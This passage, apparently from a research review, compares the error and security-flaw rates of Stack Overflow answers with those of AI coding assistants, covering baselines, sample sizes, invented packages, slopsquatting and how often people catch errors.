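The AI's average covers all 170 questions, but the educators' average covers only the 134 they answered, because the students had solved the others themselves or no longer needed help. If those other 36 questions were easy, they would have raised the AI's average, but they can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Flash would have needed to average 4.86 out of 5 on those 36 if it had only tied with the educators on the shared 134.

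More seriously, the researchers developed the AI's instructions by trying many versions on these same questions and keeping what scored best, while the educators had no chance to adjust their answers to the scoring. The scorer was also approximate. In a check on 100 answers, it matched the expert's score exactly 55% of the time and came within one point 92% of the time. A fairer test would use questions from the following year's course, with the instructions fixed beforehand.

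### Making the two sides comparable

Researchers should choose the questions before anyone knows how either side performed. They should not sample from past human or AI failures unless they want to study hard cases. Filtering the answers later can skew the comparison in a similar way. If researchers drop code that doesn't compile, they should report how much they dropped from each side, because a user has to deal with those answers too. If the user might have received no answer on the forum, the comparison should also include unanswered questions and count the lack of an answer as an outcome.

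People and AI should do the same task. One way is to give both identical instructions about whether to write a fragment or a full program. Another is to let each answer in its usual form, ask developers to build a working program from each answer, and compare the finished programs. The second method takes more work, but it addresses the problem in Lee and colleagues' study because the comparison then includes the lines that a user adds to a forum answer.

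A fair comparison would also give security instructions to both people and AI, or to neither. The forum authors had received none, but in a further test, Lee and colleagues added them to GPT-5's prompts. The researchers counted how many files used each of 13 risky functions unsafely, counting a file once for each function it misused. The total fell from 143 to 65, but the improvement was uneven. Unsafe use of strcpy dropped from nine files to two, while unsafe use of read, which has no clearly safer substitute, dropped only from 13 to 12.

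Using the same scanner on human and AI code can still favour one side. Improta and colleagues also ran Pylint, which checks the quality of Python code, and it reported 429,247 problems in the human functions and 185,110 in GPT-3.5's. Almost half of the human problems (202,259) came from one rule against using parts of a program marked as internal, which developers of large projects often do on purpose. Without that rule, the human total falls from 2.3 times GPT-3.5's to about 1.3 times. The researchers checked a random selection of findings and saw no systematic errors, but they didn't estimate each tool's error rate separately for human and AI code.

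### Human answers that AI helped write, and AI answers that people wrote

Old forum answers are probably in the models' training data. An assistant will look more capable than it would on a new problem if it has memorised a good accepted answer, and it will reproduce the flaws in any bad code it has memorised. Improta and colleagues argue that memorisation would make the AI functions more like the human ones, so the true differences may be larger than the measured ones. Whether this matters depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform, as with the remembered fixes in SusVibes.

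Lee and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by choosing questions posted after the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data ends. But by then many people were using AI, and some of those who wrote the human answers may have used it despite Stack Overflow's ban. Lee and colleagues don't report checking for this.

AI-written answers in the human sample make people and AI look more alike. Suppose people have flaws in 10% of answers and AI in 6%, but AI wrote a quarter of the supposedly human answers. The measured human rate is then 9%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3. As long as the AI-written answers resemble those in the AI sample, the gap shrinks by their share of the human sample, which can hide a real difference but can't reverse it.

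Questions answered before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid the problem of people using AI to answer, but AI assistants are more likely to have memorised them. Newer questions reduce the risk of memorisation, but people may have used AI to answer them. The only way to avoid both problems is to write new questions and have people answer them under observation without AI. This is expensive, and it replaces forum volunteers, who pick questions they can answer, with paid participants, who work through whatever comes next.

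### Who the people are

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. For the review, they turned their recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines into a checklist that other researchers can also use.

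The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reports to include the number of participants in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use during the test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why and offer another point of reference.

Such questions are hard to answer for forum baselines. Nobody knows how many different people wrote Lee and colleagues' 113 answers, how experienced they were, how long they took or whether they tested their code. This hardly matters for a user who would have copied whatever the forum offered, because the answer is the same whoever wrote it, but it matters a great deal for the claim that AI writes safer or less safe code than "developers". More is known about Van Mullem and colleagues' educators, who taught the course and whose job included answering these questions.

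A more basic objection is that tests made for people don't measure the same thing in AI. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) compare using such tests on AI to using a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may return a number even though the arm has no pulse. They mainly criticize claims that a model has human-like intelligence or personality because it scores well on an exam or a questionnaire.

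The technical requirement behind their argument is measurement invariance. If X stands for the answers on a test, ξ for the trait that the test is supposed to measure and g for the group that someone belongs to, the condition is

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

where F is the probability distribution of the answers. In other words, test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they come from. If the condition fails for people and AI, equal scores don't show equal levels of the trait.

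This objection applies much less to flaws in code. A login page that lets strangers in is faulty whether a person or an AI wrote it, and counting such pages requires no claim about the author's mind. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing AI with people on human tests can offer valuable insights into what models can do.

But the objection does apply to conclusions that go beyond the tested tasks. An employer can reasonably assume that a developer who solves a difficult problem will also manage easier ones, because these skills tend to be correlated in people. Making the same assumption about an AI assistant requires separate evidence.

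The condition also applies to scanners. The hidden quantity is whether the code has a real flaw, and the test result is whether the tool reports one. A fair scanner would be equally likely to report the same flaw in human and AI code, and equally likely to raise a false alarm on clean code from either source. The Pylint rule about internal parts probably raises false alarms at different rates for the two.

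### How many answers are enough

The number of answers needed depends mainly on how small a difference would matter. Suppose a company wants to know whether an assistant is at most 2 percentage points worse than its developers, and suppose that both really have flaws in 5% of their answers. The 2 points are its non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that it has decided in advance to tolerate. A standard formula for the number of answers per side is

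n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860

The 1.96 limits the chance of accepting an assistant that is really 2 points worse to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of accepting an assistant that is really as good as the developers. The terms in the second pair of brackets describe the random variation on each side of the comparison.

If people and the AI answer the same questions, their flaws are likely to be correlated, so the study can be smaller. The number of questions needed is close to n times one minus the correlation. The last column uses a correlation of 0.45, from Hamer and colleagues' snippets.

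| Tolerated shortfall | Answers per side, different questions | Questions answered by both sides, correlation 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 7,460 | about 4,100 |
| 2 points | about 1,860 | about 1,030 |
| 5 points | about 300 | about 160 |

The correlation of 0.45 may be too optimistic for most work, because it comes from questions where about four-fifths of the snippets had findings. If the correlation were 0.1, the 2-point margin would require nearly 1,700 shared questions. The 5-point margin requires fewer questions, but when developers have a flaw rate of 5%, it would allow an assistant with twice as many flaws.

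An assistant that is better than people is easier to approve. If its true flaw rate were 4% instead of 5%, about 750 answers per side would be enough for the 2-point margin. A company that expects an improvement can plan a smaller study, but the study will probably be inconclusive if the assistant is only as good as its developers.

By these standards, Lee and colleagues' 113 questions and Hamer and colleagues' 108 pairs are too few to detect small differences in flaw rates. Asking a model each question three times, as Lee and colleagues did, shows how much its answers vary, but adds less information than asking three times as many questions. If a question tends to produce a flawed answer, it will probably do so on every attempt, and each question still has only one human answer for comparison.

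## How the kinds of error differ

An error rate counts a dead link and a security flaw in a login page equally. This matters when comparing people with AI assistants because their typical errors differ. Both leave out checks, but forum answers also go out of date, and pasted copies miss later corrections. Assistants misread requests and invent functions or whole packages.

### Answers that have gone out of date

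A forum answer can be right when posted and wrong a few years later because the software has changed. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected 52,177 answers that had drawn comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "obsolete", and examined 669 that really were out of date. Of these, 31.7% were out of date because a library or other outside software had changed, and 30.9% because the programming language had changed. One answer recommended a C# component for storing objects, and three minutes later another user pointed out that the component was obsolete and named a replacement.

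For 58.4% of the collected answers, a warning comment like this came within 24 hours, so many were probably already out of date when posted. The sample may exaggerate this share, because an answer that went out of date after most people had stopped reading it may never have drawn a comment.

Users later updated only 20.5% of the 669 answers and added a newer answer for 6.3%. In a check that didn't depend on comments, Zhang and colleagues looked for answers that mention RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. They found 10,793 that mentioned an RFC with a newer replacement, and users had updated 611 of these (5.7%). The rest aren't necessarily wrong, since a new RFC may leave the relevant rule unchanged.

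An outdated answer can still be useful. The researchers classed 63.8% of the 669 truly outdated answers as "legacy" answers, which still work in some cases, such as for someone with an older version of the software. The rest no longer work.

### Missed fixes and missing checks

When someone corrects a forum answer, the copies in other people's programs stay as they were. In *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security*, Jallow, Schilling and colleagues compared the edit histories of 1.5 million snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Projects seemed to have copied 4,755 snippet versions, and the forum had a newer version for 2,405 of these (51%). The researchers found no sign that any project had ever adopted a later edit.

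One of the copies was Java code for handling XML, a format for structured data. A developer added it to Lucene-Solr, a widely used search program, in January 2012. Years later, a commenter on Stack Overflow pointed out that the code could let an attacker read confidential data, and a corrected version appeared there in March 2021. Lucene-Solr still had the old version when the researchers checked.

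Most missed edits do far less damage. The outdated copies came from 2,290 posts, and only 26 of those posts contained a fix for a bug or security weakness that a project had missed. Those 26 affected 43 projects. The true number is probably higher, because the method finds only flaws that somebody had mentioned on the forum. But a baseline that counted every outdated copy as an error would make people look much worse than these results justify.

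Other snippets lacked a safeguard from the beginning. A C snippet from 2008 passes characters straight to isspace, a function that tests for blank space. C programs must convert each character to a non-negative number first. Without that step, plain English text works, but an accented letter may make the program behave unpredictably. A commenter noticed the omission in 2016 and the fix followed 20 days later, but four projects kept the old version. Jallow and colleagues also list snippets that don't validate input or check a returned value.

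People may leave such lines out to keep an example short, and an experienced reader can put them back. Assistants leave out checks too, and Improta and colleagues suspected that this was partly why the older models' functions were so short.

### Misread requests and invented functions

In *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhuo, He and colleagues classified the mistakes models make when calling library functions. They took Python and Java code from GitHub, hid either a function's name or its arguments (the values a program passes to it), and had three models fill the gap. When a model's code differed from the developer's, reviewers decided whether it was wrong and, if so, how.

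The table gives the results in Python for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the model that matched developers most often. The examples come from the whole study.

| Kind of difference | Example | Share, function names | Share, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | Taking the absolute value of each coordinate when the task needs a distance | 23.6% | 6.5% |
| Invented | Calling a function, setCubic, that does not exist | 29.4% | 23.0% |
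| Missing part | Leaving out an argument that the function requires | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| Unneeded part | Initialising a library that the previous call has already initialised | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| No error | Choosing a different but suitable function for plotting | 32.5% | 34.4% |

These are shares of the cases where the model and the developer made different choices, so they are much higher than the error rates across all cases. Qwen2.5-Coder chose the same Python function as the developer 85.4% of the time. If the reviewed cases were typical, it invented a function in about 4% of all cases.

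In the distance example, the model misread the request. For a point 3 metres across and 4 metres up, the distance is 5 metres, but the model's function would return 3 and 4. Such code may run without an error message even though it doesn't compute what the user asked for. *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a 2024 study of errors in AI-written code, likewise found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially frequent. Both studies used older models, and current ones may misread requests less often.

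The study gives only limited evidence of which mistakes are peculiar to models. Missing and unneeded parts were already categories in earlier research on developers' mistakes, so people make those too. Zhuo and colleagues added the categories for wrong purpose and invention because these stood out in the models' output. But they used the developers' code as the reference and didn't measure how often developers make each mistake. They also left out outdated functions, which are hard to recognise in an isolated snippet, so the study can't show whether models share this typical forum error.

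Invention, such as calling a function that doesn't exist, is the error most likely to be peculiar to models, though this may have more to do with testing than with who wrote the code. A developer who makes this mistake usually gets an error message when they run the program, and fixes the call before publishing it. The models in this study couldn't run their code. An agent that tests its own code should remove many invented functions the same way, but its tests are less likely to expose a misread request if it wrote them from the same misunderstanding.

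Current models also tend to produce more than the user asked for, such as the needless background that Hu and colleagues' engineers noted. The excess mostly wastes the reader's time, but extra code also creates more places for the other kinds of error to occur.

### Invented packages

A package is a bundle of code that programmers can download and use. Python developers usually get packages from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript developers from one called npm. An assistant may recommend a package that isn't in the registry because the model made up the name.

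Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, whose weights are free to download. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and found rates between 3.6% and 5.0%. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.8%, similar to the others. The lowest rate was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's 3.6% in the earlier study. All five models are smaller or older than the strongest ones now available, and none could look up a package before recommending it, which many agents can do.

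The models rank differently depending on whether invented packages are counted per package mentioned or per answer. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package (5.0%) but the lowest per answer (2.2%), mainly because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. Among its answers with usable code, about 3.1% named an invented package, which would put it in the middle of the five models.

Invented packages are also easy to miscount. A Python program that uses the image package Pillow imports it under the name PIL, so someone counting carelessly would treat correct code as an invention. Mistakes like this inflated the rates in earlier versions of Churilov's paper. Correcting them and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some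 of them very small, and found a rate of 24.7% for Python. Counting modules that come with Python as inventions would have raised that rate to 32.3%. The detector in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package names from models that run on a user's own computer, but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI.

Most package names that models invent are neither misspellings nor names of packages that have since been removed. In Spracklen and colleagues' Python results, 13.4% of invented names were within two characters of a real name, and only 0.17% belonged to packages recently removed from PyPI. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages recommended for the wrong language. Models that named a wider variety of packages tended to invent a larger share of them.

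Models also invented packages more often when asked about newer topics. The researchers attribute this partly to the cutoff date of a model's training data, which would make the error similar to an outdated forum answer. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, because Churilov's models came out long after 2023, yet 3.1% of the packages they named for Stack Overflow questions from 2023 were invented, compared with 2.3% for older questions. Perhaps models have less text about newer topics to learn from.

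Neither study gave the tasks to people, so there is no human rate to compare with these figures. People do mistype package names, and attackers have long exploited this by registering common misspellings.

### Malicious recommendations

Attackers can use both forums and assistants to get harmful packages onto other people's computers. *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign*, a report from the software-security company Sonatype, describes a Stack Overflow user who recommended a malicious package as the solution to unrelated questions. According to IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024), people downloaded the package at least 264 times almost overnight. The answer did what the user intended, so it wasn't a mistake in the ordinary sense.

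With an assistant, an attacker can simply register a package under a name that models tend to invent and wait for users to install it, without posting a recommendation. This is usually called slopsquatting, a term that *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces to a conversation in April 2025. The attack depends on models inventing the same name repeatedly, which they often do. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, while 39% never did.

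The security researcher Bar Lanyado tested how far such a name can spread. Models kept recommending a package called huggingface-cli, although the real tool is installed under a different name. Aikido, another software-security company, reports that Lanyado uploaded an empty package under the invented name and that it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. The technology company Alibaba had copied the installation command into the public instructions for one of its projects, so anyone who followed them was relying on a human source that contained an AI error.

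Real attacks on invented names seem to be less common so far. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. By accident, 104 of the invented names had become public, but people registered those no more often than the rest (about 1% in both groups). That is only weak reassurance, since the main comparison could not have reliably detected a rise in the registration rate to anything below about 10%.

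If an assistant invents a package name and an attacker later registers it, the same answer becomes far more dangerous. Installing the package would have failed before, but now it succeeds and runs the attacker's code. A study that only checks whether names exist in the registry would also stop counting this one as an error, so its measured error rate would fall even though the risk to users had increased.

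### Weighting errors by severity

To compare sources by the harm they do, multiply the number of errors of each kind by the average harm of one such error, and add up the results:

H = n₁h₁ + n₂h₂ + n₃h₃ + …

Here n is the number of errors of one kind, h is their average harm and H is the total expected harm. The table uses invented numbers for 1,000 answers from each source and assumes that nobody catches the errors in advance. The harm figures are in hours of lost work.

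| Kind of error | Forum snippets | Assistant | Hours lost per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated call that still works | 60 | 20 | 1 |
| Invented package | 0 | 50 | 1 |
| Missing security check | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| **Total errors** | 100 | 100 | |
| **Total hours lost** | 860 | 670 | |

The assistant and the forum each have 100 errors, but the forum's do 28% more harm. If the assistant made another 100 outdated calls, it would have twice as many errors as the forum but still do less harm (770 hours).

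If one invented package in 100 is malicious and takes 1,000 hours to clean up, the average harm from an invented package rises from 1 hour to about 11, and the assistant's total rises to about 1,170 hours. The forum is then the better source, although neither source makes more errors than before.

With these numbers, the ranking changes once about one invented package in 260 is malicious, which would be about nine of Churilov's 2,282 names. One of the 2,282 is known to have carried malware, and nobody inspected the contents of 22 others, so even this unusually detailed study wouldn't settle which source is better. The number of names is also only a rough guide to the risk, because an attacker would probably choose names that models suggest often.

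Severity scores are least reliable when they depend only on the type of flaw, because the harm also depends on where the code runs, which a scanner such as Semgrep can't determine from the code. Some of the developers who replied to Verdi and colleagues said their programs were never exposed online, and a weakness in such a program may do no harm. By contrast, other users had copied the 43 projects in Jallow and colleagues' study an average of 1,085 times each, and had copied one of them 16,121 times. A flaw in such a project could do far more harm than the same flaw in a private script.

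In Verdi and colleagues' study, reviewers' first verdicts on whether snippets were vulnerable agreed only slightly better than chance, and there is little reason to expect better agreement when people judge by hand how serious a flaw is. Labels can also mislead. An answer that no longer works may waste ten minutes of its reader's time, while a "legacy" answer, which sounds less serious, can leave data exposed for years if it recommends an old encryption method that still runs.

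A range of plausible harms for each kind of error is therefore better than a single score, because it lets a team check whether the ranking changes within that range. In the hypothetical example, the estimate for missing security checks matters very little, because the assistant does less harm at any value above one hour. The estimate for invented packages matters a great deal, because the ranking reverses once their average harm exceeds 4.8 hours. A team in this position should spend its time finding out how often its assistant recommends packages that don't exist, and whether anyone has registered those names.

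## Which errors are noticed before they do harm

Severity matters only for errors that nobody corrects in time. The catch rate is the share of errors that someone notices and corrects before they do harm. An error that passes every check and reaches use is an escaped error:

escaped errors = answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

People can miss more errors from a more accurate source if they catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a forum is wrong 8% of the time and its users catch half of the errors. In 1,000 answers, they miss 40 of the 80 errors. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time but its users catch only a tenth of the errors, they miss 45 of the 50 errors in 1,000 answers.

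Setting the two totals equal gives the break-even catch rate, which is the share of the assistant's errors that users must catch for it to do as well as the forum:

break-even catch rate = 1 − (forum error rate / assistant error rate) × (1 − forum catch rate)

With these figures, the break-even rate is 1 − (8/5) × 0.5 = 20%. If forum users caught 80% of errors instead of 50%, it would rise to 68%. At the original 50%, an assistant that was wrong less than 4% of the time would leave fewer uncaught errors than the forum, even if nobody checked its answers.

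Catch rates also differ by kind of error. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to solve 112 SusVibes tasks securely. Someone who ran only the functional tests would have caught 23 of those failures (21%), the ones where the code didn't work.

### Programmers who had to judge AI answers

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They judged its answers mainly against the accepted ones but also consulted documentation and tutorials. The error rate was 52% overall, 45% for popular questions and 58% for unpopular ones. Errors were therefore more common where a user probably has fewer other pages to check against.

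Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then rated answers to up to eight of these questions. For each question they saw ChatGPT's answer and the human one in random order, with the same formatting. ChatGPT's answer was wrong for five of the eight. The participants could run code and search the web, but couldn't look up the question on Stack Overflow. They had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. If that rate held for all 517 answers, about 20% of them would contain an error that the reader missed.

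The 39% figure is very imprecise. The participants gave 56 pairs of ratings, and if five-eighths of these involved a wrong ChatGPT answer, the figure is based on about 35 judgements. That gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23% to 56%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the judgements came from only 12 people and covered only five wrong answers.

A study this small can show that programmers miss errors even when they are looking for them and can run the code, but not how often professionals using a current assistant would catch them. Newer models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. In a small check by Kabir and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly answered 6 of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong.

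The study also lacks a catch rate for wrong human answers, so nobody can calculate the break-even rate from its results.

A larger experiment tested how well people recognise errors in short pieces of code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers a series of functions, each with an AI-written assertion. Developers use assertions, lines of code that raise an error if a stated condition is false, to check that a function works. One function returned the elements two lists share, without repeats. Its incorrect assertion kept the repeats, so it would have rejected some correct results.

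The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately, but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' age matters less here than it would in a measurement of error rates, because the researchers chose the mix of correct and incorrect assertions.

Reviewers with those accuracy rates would also reject many correct assertions. If 10 of 100 assertions were wrong, they would reject about 5 of the wrong ones and 23 of the 90 correct ones. Of the assertions they kept, 7% would still be wrong, down from only 10% before the review. Because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything, a catch rate should be reported with the share of good answers that the same people reject.

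### What a forum page shows

A reader on Stack Overflow can see an answer's votes, acceptance mark, comments and date, along with any competing answers. These signs help readers catch more errors only if they differ between right and wrong answers.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (Amendola, Rulli and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on acceptance, though its aim was to test whether askers favour men's answers (it found no such bias). Paid online workers with jobs in information technology chose the better of two answers to each question, without seeing who wrote them or which one the asker had accepted. On the 184 questions with usable results, the workers' choice matched the accepted answer 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

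The workers chose the better answer in each pair, and both answers may be correct or both wrong, so the 34% disagreement isn't the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose that only one answer works in 32% of the pairs, and that askers and workers always recognise it. If they choose at random in the other 68%, they will agree 66% of the time (32% + 34%). Acceptance would then always identify the working answer when only one works. But acceptance could also produce 66% agreement if it were only slightly informative about every pair.

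The workers also often disagreed with each other, with an agreement score of only 0.30, where 0 is chance. When they disagreed with the asker, the asker may well have been right, perhaps because the asker had tried the answer in a real program. An asker's acceptance of an answer doesn't seem to indicate that it is secure, since accepted answers in Chen and colleagues' sample were insecure as often as the rest.

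Votes partly reflect who wrote an answer. Amendola and colleagues cite earlier research in which users were more likely to upvote posts by people with a high reputation, regardless of quality.

A critical comment is more useful because it can name the fault, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. The C snippet that passed unconverted characters to isspace was online for eight years before anyone pointed out the problem. Dates help readers spot outdated answers if they know when the software changed. Readers can also find errors by comparing rival answers, as four of the 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study did. But Stack Overflow averages only about 1.5 answers per question, so often there is nothing to compare.

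All of these signs disappear when someone pastes the code into a program. They may also disappear when an assistant draws on a forum answer, unless it links to the page and the user opens the link. None of this research measured how many wrong forum answers readers catch, so the 50% in the opening example is an assumption.

### What an assistant's answer shows

Users of an assistant have no votes or comments to go by, so they have to judge an answer by its tone, its explanation, and any sources, test results or warnings.

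An assistant's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is wrong. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) complained that an assistant "says garbage very confidently", describing code that didn't exist in the project. Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers used tentative words such as "perhaps" about 10% less often than human answers did. When a forum author writes "I guess", readers have a reason to check the answer.

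Some assistants will state how confident they are if a user asks. These figures are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Even imperfect figures can help people decide which answers to check. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 errors and a team has time to check 200. If the 200 least confident answers contain 30 of the errors, checking them can catch up to 60% of the total. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the same work will catch about 20%. A team can measure how closely the two are related by asking the assistant a few hundred of the team's own past questions with known answers, and requesting a confidence figure for each. That would be better evidence than the developers' impressions of tone, which come from interviews and don't measure how often confident answers were wrong.

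Explanations can also mislead. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) notes that some programmers check the model's code only by asking the model to explain it. Kaufman and colleagues tested something similar by adding comments that described the assertions, and found that the comments didn't improve people's judgements overall. Inaccurate or incomplete comments led to worse judgements than accurate ones, yet people who saw such comments were more confident than those who saw none (4.25 out of 5 versus 3.99).

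Links to sources let a user check an answer, but GPT-3.5 invented some links in Kabir and colleagues' sample. *User Misconceptions* suggests that merely believing an assistant can search a programming library's official documentation may make people trust its answers about that library more. Testing the code gives stronger evidence that it works, but usually misses security flaws, as in SusVibes.

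### Warnings about insecure code

An assistant can also catch errors in what the user gives it. For *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 300 Stack Overflow questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. One asker wanted to know why extra characters appeared at the end of some web addresses. The asker's code also turned off the checks on server certificates. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all gave a working fix for the extra characters, but none mentioned the certificates.

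Forum users had pointed out the security flaw in half of the questions. In the other half, where nobody had, the researchers changed details such as variable names so that the models were less likely to recognise the code from training.

| Model | Warned, where forum users had flagged the flaw | Warned, where nobody had |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 17% |
| Llama 3 | 28% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 12% |

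Someone who asked all three models would have received at least one warning for 71 of the 150 flaws that forum users had flagged (47%) and for 34 of the other 150 (23%). Sajadi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on the flagged flaws because they had seen the forum's warnings in training. Another possible reason is that the flaws people notice are also easier for models to detect.

These results don't show that the forum warns more often, because the researchers chose the questions so that forum users had warned about every flaw in one half and none in the other. If forum users warn about insecure code in a share f of all the questions that contain it, GPT-4 Turbo's overall warning rate would be 0.40f + 0.167(1 − f), which is higher than f whenever f is below about 22%. Nobody has reported f, so either rate could be higher. The assistant's warning also comes with the answer,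 whereas a forum comment may come years later. All three models date from 2024, and current ones may warn more often.

A warning about an error prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Sajadi and colleagues also examined conversations with ChatGPT that developers had shared publicly. In 69 of them, ChatGPT brought up security before the user did, often only in general terms. The user followed up in 14 of those conversations.

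### Writing code with and without an assistant

Some experiments compare the security of code that people write with and without an assistant, after any checking they choose to do. In 2023, two such experiments with early versions of OpenAI's Codex model reached different conclusions. Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with the assistant produced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without it. Perry and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security tasks in several languages. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to overestimate its security. Asare and colleagues found in a third study that 25 programmers wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on a harder problem, but that Copilot made no difference on an easier one.

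Newer experiments haven't found a clear effect in either direction. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues asked 159 developers to build part of a web application with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers checked for five common flaws and gave each program a point for every flaw it avoided. Average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences was statistically significant.

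The groups differed more on some individual flaws than they did on average. About 19% of the Gemini users stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of the developers without AI. But at least 93% of the programs in every group lacked protection against forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser perform an unwanted action. The scores cover only programs that worked, so they exclude 12 of the 53 people with free Gemini, six of those without AI and three of those with paid Gemini.

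In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers complete one task with GitHub Copilot, then running GPT-4o, and a different task without Copilot. One task was to open a secure connection to a server, and the other was to get permission to read data from a Gmail account. Two reviewers checked the code by hand and found no fully secure program in either group.

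On the Gmail task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. Insecure programs were equally common in both groups, but Copilot users produced twice as many working but insecure programs. At work, the developers without Copilot would presumably have continued until their code worked, and it would probably have had similar flaws.

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated Code* (Egli and Balebako, 2026) attributes the conflicting results in this field largely to inconsistent methods and contexts. The choice of which flaws to study is probably a major reason. Assistants seem to help with well-known problems such as password storage. Other flaws are so common that a study can't detect any effect. For example, none of the 44 secure-connection programs in Mousavi and colleagues' study checked that the certificate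 belonged to the right server, whether or not the developer had used Copilot.

Results also depend on the participants. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports that AI helped novices with debugging, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. The paper describes some of its results as too coarse for firm conclusions. The studies also used different models and were often too small to detect modest effects. Jost and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from Gemini.

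### Noticing flaws while doing something else

Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. Three of the 44 said no after using Copilot, and eight said no after working without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant. It may also partly reflect unfinished work, since more than half of the developers without Copilot failed to get the Gmail program working and so had an obvious reason to say no.

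Bappy and colleagues watched 14 professional developers each complete a coding task with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks didn't mention security, although each developer had just discussed it in an interview. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem. One noticed that the new code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could have edited another person's profile. The other asked the assistant whether there were any further security concerns.

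| Study | What people were doing | Share who noticed, or of errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues | Rating answers for correctness | 61% of wrong answers |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Judging whether assertions were correct | 49% of incorrect assertions |
| Mousavi and colleagues, without Copilot | Writing code, then assessing its security | 18% of developers |
| Mousavi and colleagues, with Copilot | Writing code, then assessing its security | 7% of developers |
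| Bappy and colleagues | Completing a coding task with Gemini | 14% of developers |

The percentages count different things, so small differences between them mean little. But people noticed far more when they were judging finished work than when they were trying to build something. Security flaws are also harder to see than many ordinary errors, which probably explains part of the gap.

In the opening example, the assistant needed a catch rate of 20% to match the forum. Users might reach that if they judged each answer carefully, but might not if they were busy building something. But the example assumed that forum users catch half of the forum's errors. If they were just as busy and caught only 18%, they would miss about 66 of the forum's 80 errors. The assistant would then be better even if its users caught none of its 50 errors. A fair comparison therefore needs catch rates for both sources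 from people working under the same conditions, with the same amount to review.

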